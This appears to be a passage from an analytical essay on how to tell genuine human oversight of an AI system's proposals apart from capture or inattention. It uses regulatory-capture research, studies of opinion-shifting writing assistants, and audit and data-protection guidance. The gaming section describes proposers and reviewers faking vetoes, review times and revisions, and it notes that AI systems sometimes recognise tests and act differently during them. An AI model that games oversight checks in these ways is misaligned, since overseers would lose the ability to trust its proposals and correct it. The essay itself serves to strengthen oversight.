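Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, and weak when regulation still does some good but less than it should. In the school budget example, the rough equivalent of strong capture is residents coming to accept 100, which leaves them worse off than no increase, judged by their old ideal of 40. The rough equivalent of weak capture would be the board talking them into 60, which by the same standard is better than no increase but worse than 40.

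### A change of mind after good advice

A principal that has listened to a good adviser can look exactly like a captured one. In both cases its position moves towards the proposer's, and it defends the new position sincerely.

American bank regulators are a difficult example. For most of the two decades before the 2007 financial crisis, they relaxed rules in ways that banks wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that bankers influenced them partly through what he calls cultural capture. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. Kwak describes an employee of a bank regulator who told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," in 2010, after the executive mistook the employee for a member of a visiting team from the new consumer protection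 bureau.

Kwak doesn't claim to have proved capture. The regulators had plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get, and a bad outcome doesn't show that their decision was unreasonable at the time. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013), he recalls that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), he fully concedes that the cause is hard to identify, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough explanations.

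Still, good advice and capture differ in what the principal's position depends on. Suppose the board commissions an honest report on the leaking roof, and residents who read it decide they want to spend 100. They would have reached the same conclusion if the board had hoped to spend 60, because the roof would have been in the same condition. Captured residents would have ended up wanting 60. The difference suggests a mirror image of Dahl's measure:

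dependence = P(principal wants x, given that the proposer wants x) − P(principal wants x, given that the proposer wants something else)

The facts must be the same in both cases. A high figure means the principal's position follows the proposer's wishes, even if those wishes are good for the principal. A low figure means the principal would have reached its position anyway, or that the proposer's advice doesn't depend on its wishes.

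Outside an experiment, nobody can observe the same residents with two different boards, but an observer can sometimes change who makes an argument. If Kwak is right about group loyalty and status, an argument should persuade regulators less when it comes from a stranger with no connection to Wall Street. If it persuades them just as well, they are probably responding to its content. However, that content may be misleading, and a stranger can repeat a misleading argument as persuasively as a banker.

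### Which moved first, and what the principal thinks unprompted

The order of events is the simplest clue. It revealed the capture in the imaginary XYZ Corporation, where the head of sales had suggested every policy before the president announced it. For each position, an observer can compare the date of the principal's first statement with the date of the proposer's first draft. If the draft nearly always comes first and the principal nearly always ends up agreeing, the principal is more likely to be captured.

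When a regulator adopts a position after the firm it regulates does, this suggests capture but does not prove it. In a case Kwak describes, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota would apply. Citibank had put its credit card business there for the favourable rules. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the regulator seemed to have acted because of the lawsuit, but deferred to the regulator anyway. The regulator's position followed the bank's, as one would expect under capture, but Kwak notes that the regulator might have reached the same view just by interpreting the statute.

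The order in which the principal and the proposer state their views can also mislead. An experienced deputy often drafts what the boss will want before the boss has said so, and the record would then show the proposal first even though the deputy was following the boss's wishes. And a principal that speaks first may be repeating something it learned from the proposer years earlier, before anyone was keeping records.

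A better method is to ask the principal for its position before it sees the proposer's briefing, and again afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with this design. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had biased, and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of those where it agreed.

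The participants' first answers show how much of their final agreement with the system came from the system itself. Someone who saw only the final answers would overestimate how often the two had agreed independently. Changing an answer would have been sensible if the system had been more accurate than the participants, but it was biased, and the researchers report that working with it made people's own judgements more biased too.

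A large difference between the principal's answers with and without a briefing is evidence of influence. If there is no difference, the principal may be independent, or it may have already absorbed the proposer's views and so give them either way.

### Comparison with people the proposer hasn't reached

To detect influence that has already changed a principal's preferences, an observer needs to compare the principal with similar people who have had little contact with the proposer. Suppose the residents' ideal rises from 40 to 100 over five years, while in similar towns whose boards ran no campaign it rises from 40 to 55. Higher prices or new public attitudes might explain 15 points of the rise, but the other 45 are specific to this town. The campaign is the most likely cause, though a local event such as the leaking roof could also be responsible.

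With officials, the comparison is harder because they choose their jobs. Kwak observes that before 2010 no federal banking agency had consumer protection as its main task, so people seldom became bank regulators to protect consumers. Regulators who sympathised with the banks may have done so before they met any bankers. Comparing the same people before and after they take the job would remove the effect of who chooses it.

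Contact with an industry also brings knowledge. In 2003 the regulator from the Smiley case proposed two more rules that would override state laws, and received more than 2,700 letters. Excluding form letters, most writers in every category opposed the rules, except in one part of the banking industry. The regulator made some changes but kept the core of its plan. Capture would produce a gap this wide between a regulator and almost everyone outside the industry. But the regulator may have understood banking law better than its critics, and people who write such letters are not a random sample of the public.

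### Other sources of information

A principal that gets all its information from the proposer cannot tell when that information is slanted. Kwak cites the law professor Wendy Wagner, who describes how interest groups can swamp an agency with complex material that it must by law consider. The agency may act in good faith and still lack the means to check what it reads.

An observer should ask where the principal gets its facts, and whether it has ever sided with another source against the proposer. A principal that relies only on the proposer for its facts is vulnerable, but that doesn't mean the proposer has misled it. A principal that has sometimes overruled the proposer because of outside evidence has shown some independence, at least on those subjects.

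The sources must also be independent of one another. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to models from five other companies. Three more models judged the answers. The judges often disagreed, but by majority vote they classed more answers as liberal than conservative for every model. The margin was 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and between 7 and 24 for the other five. A manager who consults three AI systems may therefore get the same slant from all three.

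Another possibility is to tell the principal about the proposer's interests and see whether its position changes. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model tried to talk people out of misconceptions. The researchers had told some of them that the model was biased against their political party. As predicted, these people held on to their misconceptions more than those who hadn't been told this. The effect was strong on four topics and close to zero on two.

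The warning made people harder to persuade, but the model was correcting errors here, so those who resisted it ended up less accurate. A principal that abandons a position after such a warning may have held it mainly because it trusted the proposer. It may also be rejecting good advice because it dislikes the proposer.

### Options that never reach the principal

A proposer can also shape what a principal wants by limiting what it considers. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticised political scientists for looking for power only in observable decisions. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

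An example from Bachrach and Baratz shows what a study of visible decisions can miss. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he does. If he obeys only because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, they say, the sentry has exercised no power, since the man would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. But an observer who watched only this encounter would not learn how the army had taught him that belief. Similarly, a study of how residents vote on each budget would miss the board's influence if the board had spent years teaching them what a good school needs.

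Suppose the board always asks residents to choose between a large new building and a small one, and never mentions repairing the old one. The residents may debate the two plans thoroughly and even reject the large one. An observer can test whether the board has limited their choice by collecting options it didn't present, such as plans from other towns or drafts it discarded, and asking the residents about them.

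If the residents prefer the repairs, the board has kept a welcome option from them, whether deliberately or not. If they dislike the repairs, the board may have left them out because it correctly foresaw this reaction, which would be anticipatory control. But captured residents might also dislike the repairs, because the board has taught them that only new buildings are good. Showing people the missing options can therefore reveal a restricted agenda, but it can't rule out that the board shaped their tastes. There is also no complete list of possible options, so the observer may overlook the same ones as the board.

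### Forming opinions with an AI system

A principal may now work out what it wants with help from the same AI system that will draft the proposals. Researchers have studied whether such help changes people's opinions by giving them assistants with opposite slants. This comes close to measuring the dependence defined above, because the researchers assign the slant at random and keep the question the same.

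In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested favourable text, some had one that suggested critical text, and others wrote alone. The assistant's slant considerably affected both what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported in a survey. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and the researchers saw a similar effect with a second topic.

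In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,291 of these writing sessions to see how the influence worked, and interviewed 19 people who had done a similar task. On average, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. The researchers infer that reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time the writers might have saved. Reading the suggestions attentively didn't protect them from influence.

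The assistant's slant also affected what people wrote about. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without an assistant.

In the interviews, writers said they felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers could choose whether to accept an idea but not which ideas they saw. Refusing a suggestion didn't fully restore their choice. Two writers who disagreed with a suggestion argued against it, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about. Another grew to trust the assistant and began accepting sentences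 without reading them to the end, so capture can also lead to inattention.

These assistants ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and the researchers had made them opinionated on purpose. Aldahoul and colleagues compared such deliberate slant with ordinary behaviour in a randomised experiment. American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model, and the team measured how far the voters' attitudes moved towards the model's position.

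| Conversations | Average effect on attitudes |
|---|---|
| All | 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position |
| Researchers told the model to argue one side | More than 10 points, compared with ordinary conversations |
| Ordinary, with no such instruction | None detected |

The last result is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from a single ordinary conversation, because the margin of error excluded the smallest shift that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The models had measurable political leanings, so a model's leaning doesn't automatically influence people. People's views shifted less when the model argued against their own party. Familiarity with AI and interest in politics made no detectable difference, so a well-informed principal may not be immune.

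If a system that drafts proposals merely answers the manager's questions, the ordinary conversations are the better guide. If it has a reason to get its plans approved, or its task is to argue for them, the 10-point effect is more relevant. Neither study followed people who worked with the same system every day for months. Over that time, small shifts might add up, or users might learn to discount the system's advice.

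AI help can also distort the record of a principal's views without changing the views themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared how the same writers came across in their own words and in AI-assisted text that they had edited and approved. The assistance distorted how others perceived the writers and their opinions. If an AI system helped write a manager's policy statement, the statement may closely match the system's proposals because of that help, not because the manager agrees with them.

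An organisation can measure this influence without slanting anyone's advice. Suppose a manager has 100 policy questions to settle. For 50 of them, chosen at random, the manager writes down a position before seeing the system's draft, and for the other 50, after seeing it. If the positions match the draft 60% of the time in the first group and 88% in the second, seeing the draft first raised agreement by about 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

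This would miss any views that the manager had already absorbed. To find those, the organisation can keep an unchanged copy of the system from the first day, with no access to the manager's later decisions, and put the same questions to it each year. If the manager's unaided positions matched the copy's answers 60% of the time at first and 85% two years later, the manager must have moved, because the copy can't change. If the working system's proposals have instead drifted away from the copy's answers and towards the positions the manager wrote down at the start, the system has adapted to the manager. A manager who has moved may have learned something true from the system, which somebody can only establish by checking the advice against evidence that the system didn't supply.

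## How should the tests be combined, and can they be gamed?

No single test separates all the conditions, so an observer has to choose a combination. Finding that a manager's views have moved towards an AI system's doesn't show whether the manager reads the system's proposals. Planting a proposal would help to show that, but not where the manager's views came from.

### What each condition predicts

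The table assumes that the proposer knows whether the principal reads the proposals, and that the principal does read them when the two share the same preferences. The private change is large enough to make the current proposals objectionable. The announced change is small, like the fall in the residents' ideal from 40 to 30.

| | Revisions | Content | Time | Seeded proposals | Private change (large) | Announced change (small) | Positions taken without briefing |
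|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory control | Real ones at first, few later | Moves from the baseline towards the principal | Enough, and more for hard items | Refuses most | Vetoes rise, then proposals adjust | Proposals shift at once | Differ from the proposals, and a briefing hardly moves them |
| Shared preferences | Few | Baseline already matches | Enough, and more for hard items | Refuses most | Vetoes rise, then proposals adjust | No shift, unless the proposer is loyal | Match the proposals |
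| Inattention | None of substance | Stays at the baseline | Too little, or unrelated to difficulty | Approves most | No new vetoes | No shift | Differ from the proposals it approves |
| Capture | Few | Matches the principal's present position but not its earlier one | Enough, and more for hard items | Refuses most that offend its present wishes, approves those that offend only its earlier ones | Vetoes rise, but the proposer may prevent such a change | No shift | Move towards the proposals after a briefing, or match them already |

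An observer can use time, seeded proposals or a large private change to tell inattention from the other three conditions, but not to tell those three from one another, no matter how often the observer repeats the tests.

The content test and a small announced change identify anticipatory control, because it is the only case in which proposals move towards wishes the proposer doesn't share. The exception is a loyal deputy, whose proposals also follow an announced change. Neither test separates inattention from capture if the observer scores content against the principal's earlier position. If the observer uses the principal's present position instead, capture looks like shared preferences, because the board already wants what the residents want, which leaves no contested items to score.

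Frequent revisions of substance are strong evidence against inattention. Few revisions are compatible with every row.

Positions that a principal takes without a briefing can help an observer distinguish capture from anticipatory control or inattention, but they can't distinguish anticipatory control from inattention. They distinguish capture from shared preferences only while briefings still change the principal's views. Once briefings stop changing them, the observer needs older records or a comparison with similar people whom the proposer hasn't reached.

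If the board hasn't noticed that the residents stopped reading, only the tests of attention can tell inattention from anticipatory control.

A principal who reads the proposals but isn't free to refuse them is also easy to misclassify. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but in some offices local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor paper on human oversight. An adviser there might have noticed a wrong category and approved it anyway. In a seeded case, that approval would have counted as a miss, so an observer should also ask reviewers what they noticed.

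If an observer has time for only three tests, they should usually be seeded proposals, a small announced change and positions taken without briefing. They show, in order, whether the principal would refuse a bad proposal, whether the proposer responds to the principal, and whether the principal's wishes are its own. Review times would mostly add evidence about attention. Where nobody can plant proposals, as with a public vote, a private change can replace the seeded ones.

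### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose an observer is studying a manager who approves an AI system's proposals to delete company records. The observer initially thinks anticipatory control and inattention are equally likely, then obtains the three results below. The percentages are invented.

| Result | Probability under anticipatory control | Probability under inattention | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
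| Review times are long enough | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| On contested items, the proposals follow the manager's position | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The manager refuses a seeded proposal | 80% | 4% | 20 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule allows the observer to multiply them:

1 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 120

The odds are now 120 to 1 in favour of anticipatory control, a probability of more than 99%. Most of the evidence comes from one seeded proposal. If the manager had approved it, that result would have favoured inattention by about 5 to 1 (96% against 20%), and the other two results would have only just outweighed it.

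But the results often aren't independent. The correct ratio for a second result takes the first as given:

P(second result | control, first result) / P(second result | inattention, first result)

Review times and the seeded proposal can overlap as evidence, because a manager has to read a proposal to notice that it names the wrong folder. If every manager who refuses the seeded proposal has also spent enough time on the week's proposals, whether or not that manager is usually attentive, then the review times add nothing once the observer knows about the refusal. Their ratio is then 1 instead of 2, and the odds fall to 60 to 1.

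The manager may also have heard about the test. Suppose one in ten inattentive managers gets a warning and reads carefully until the test is over, refusing the seed 80% of the time. The chance that an inattentive manager refuses it is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 4% = 11.6%

The ratio for the seed falls from 20 to about 7, and the odds to about 21 to 1.

Planting more seeds in the same week would help only a little. A warned manager would refuse as many as an attentive one, so even 50 refusals couldn't raise the ratio above 10. Seeds planted on unannounced dates over a year would be much more informative, because few managers could keep up the extra attention for that long.

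The content result could also be misleading if the manager stopped reading only last month, because the AI system may still be following preferences it learned earlier. Its proposals would then match the manager's position as well as they would if the manager were still in control.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Time | Content | Seed | Odds of control against inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
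| The results are independent | 2 | 3 | 20 | 120 to 1 |
| Refusing the seed implies enough time | 1 | 3 | 20 | 60 to 1 |
| One in ten inattentive managers had a warning | 1 | 3 | 6.9 | 21 to 1 |
| Any inattention began too recently to affect the proposals | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 7 to 1 |

Odds of 7 to 1 still favour control, which is a probability of about 87%. That might be enough for a manager who tidies old invoices, but not for one who approves changes to a hospital's drug records.

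These odds also leave out capture. Suppose the observer initially considered control, inattention and capture equally likely, and that a captured manager would produce the three results as often as one in control. Even if the results were independent, the final odds of control, inattention and capture would be 120 to 1 to 120. Inattention would be nearly ruled out, but control and capture would each have a probability of just under 50%.

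Multiplying the test results together can hide a conflict between them that would help explain the manager's behaviour. A manager who takes plenty of time but approves the seeds may not know enough to recognise the fault, or may be afraid to refuse. One who decides quickly but refuses the seeds may be skilled, or may have done most of the thinking earlier, while writing the system's instructions.

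Suppose the manager refuses 80% of the seeds but rarely vetoes real proposals, even though many of them seem objectionable. Then either the seeds were easier to catch than the real proposals, refusing a real proposal has a downside that refusing a seed doesn't, or the observer has misjudged what the manager finds acceptable.

### When people are judged by the measures

People whose pay or reputation depends on one of these measures can often improve it without reviewing any better. Vetoes are the easiest to produce. Suppose a company treats fewer than 20 refusals in 1,000 proposals as suspicious. A manager who reads nothing can refuse 20 at random. If 200 of the proposals are objectionable, the manager will stop only about 4 of them. The proposer can help by including a few absurd proposals for the manager to refuse. A second reviewer could expose both tricks by examining the refused proposals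 as well as the approved ones.

Targets can also suppress vetoes. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

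Review time is just as easy to inflate, because a reviewer can leave a proposal open while answering email. If software enforces a two-minute minimum, people will learn to wait that long. Checking whether review time rises with difficulty makes cheating a little harder, but a reviewer who knows about the check can leave longer proposals open longer.

A proposer and a reviewer can manufacture revisions without discussing it. The proposer leaves an obvious mistake in each draft, the reviewer corrects it, and the file shows changes to every draft. Counting only substantive changes helps, but the proposer can still inflate a draft to give the reviewer something substantial to cut.

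Even honest reviewers may put more effort into proving that they reviewed something. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) studied this in company accounting, where managers review estimates and compare results with budgets to catch errors. The study drew on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' auditors. The staff said auditors expected more and more documentation of these reviews, with little or no benefit. Because many of the reviews rest on judgement, each added detail led to more questions, which required more documents.

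This is evidence of a burden rather than of cheating, and it comes largely from the people who bear that burden. Organisations connected with auditors and finance executives supported the research, and Fogarty and colleagues didn't measure whether the reviews got better or worse. Most of their interviewees thought the law requiring companies to assess their controls had improved financial reporting.

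Seeded proposals stop working when reviewers recognise them. If a reviewer recognises a share r of the seeds and refuses all of those, and refuses a share d of the rest, then

measured detection rate = r + (1 − r)d

A reviewer who recognises half the seeds but catches only 2% of other objectionable proposals would appear to have a detection rate of 51%. An odd file name can give a seed away, and colleagues can warn each other. AI systems also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

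Proposers can also satisfy an announced change in name only. A school board whose residents ask for less spending on buildings might cut that item and add the same amount to "maintenance", so the observer should check the whole budget. A manager asked to take a position without briefing can cheat more simply, by asking the AI system for its opinion the evening before and writing it down as their own.

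A measure is hardest to game when reviewing properly is the easiest way to score well. Seeded proposals made by altering real ones come close to this if nothing else gives them away, because the reviewer has to read everything to find them. Second reviews of randomly chosen decisions also come close, provided they count mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals.

It may also help to respond to poor results by correcting workloads and procedures before blaming individuals, because reviewers who expect that response have less reason to hide what they miss. The EDPS argues that when an operator misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were adequate.

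### What official bodies accept as evidence

American auditors must assess whether a company's internal checks on its accounts work, including reviews by managers. An auditor who finds no misstatements in the accounts can't conclude from this that a check is effective, and has to test the check directly. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a body for the auditing profession, summarises this guidance from the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

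Confirming that a manager signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Asking the company's management about the review isn't sufficient either. The auditor should look for evidence of how the manager identified and investigated significant differences from what they expected, and what they concluded. Other relevant points include what would prompt the manager to investigate, the manager's competence and authority, and the information the manager used.

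The regulator still finds auditors who fall short of this. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists failure to evaluate a reviewer's specific procedures among the common deficiencies. The PCAOB (2026) identified the same failure in two audits by PwC, one of the largest audit firms. In one audit, managers at an energy company had reviewed the oil and gas production forecasts used to value newly acquired properties. PwC chose to test that review but didn't evaluate how the managers judged whether some of the assumptions were reasonable. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

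In Britain, evidence of genuine human review can determine which legal rules apply. Data protection law requires special safeguards for significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, warned that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). Routine agreement alone wasn't enough, which is sensible because a low veto rate is weak evidence of disengagement, but the organisation had to show that the review was genuine.

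The ICO later examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. It held voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Most employers thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

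In the ICO's case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated. An observer who averaged the manager's review times across all candidates, or planted test cases only among the green ones, would miss how little review the red candidates get.

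Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) therefore requires meaningful involvement in every decision that an organisation doesn't want to treat as solely automated. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
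- consider the relevant data

Organisations should also keep a record of how the person was involved. Occasional spot checks don't satisfy the guidance, because some decisions would then receive no review. Organisations can still use random samples to test a reviewer, as long as the samples don't replace the review. Reviewing every decision is demanding, since 1,000 applicants at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The EDPS is more willing to accept sampling where there are too many decisions to check individually, though it warns that harm may already have happened by the time someone checks.

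The ICO also gives little weight to work done in advance. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO treats the decision as human. But designing a system that evaluates people doesn't count as meaningful involvement in its later decisions. Even if a manager's written instructions gave real control over how an AI system judges people, the ICO would still expect someone to assess each judgement.

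The guidance isn't yet settled law. The ICO's consultation was due to close on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later that year (*AI and recruitment*, 2026). A statutory code of practice is to follow.

Both data protection bodies mention active tests. The EDPS cites the planted images used in airport screening as a way to keep operators alert and measure their attention. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit advice, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. As the advice is worded, reviewers receive this information after disagreeing with the AI system, so the exercise may test whether they stand by a refusal rather than whether they notice a fault. In the same advice, the ICO asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it and to give reviewers manageable caseloads.

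The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

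Article 14 of the Act expects the people in charge to monitor a system, detect and interpret problems, intervene, and decide when to stop it. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that this assumes almost superhuman abilities and could leave oversight an empty shell. They ask how human involvement should be benchmarked, and mention decision quality and error rates as possibilities. Seeded proposals and second reviews could provide those error rates. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works.

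Most of these demands match the table's columns for revisions, time and seeded proposals, so they mainly guard against inattention. The emphasis on authority also covers reviewers who notice a fault but don't dare to refuse. There is much less about whether proposals follow the principal's wishes, partly because the rules treat the system's output as something to check rather than as an attempt to anticipate the reviewer.

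Attentive reviewers may also apply the wrong standard. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the law aimed at fair treatment, longer review times would not have corrected this.

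A captured manager could meet most of the official demands by reading every proposal, understanding the system, having full authority to refuse and keeping a careful log. The EDPS comes closest to a test for capture. It suggests that auditors consider whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing the system's, but this would miss views the operator had already absorbed from the system.
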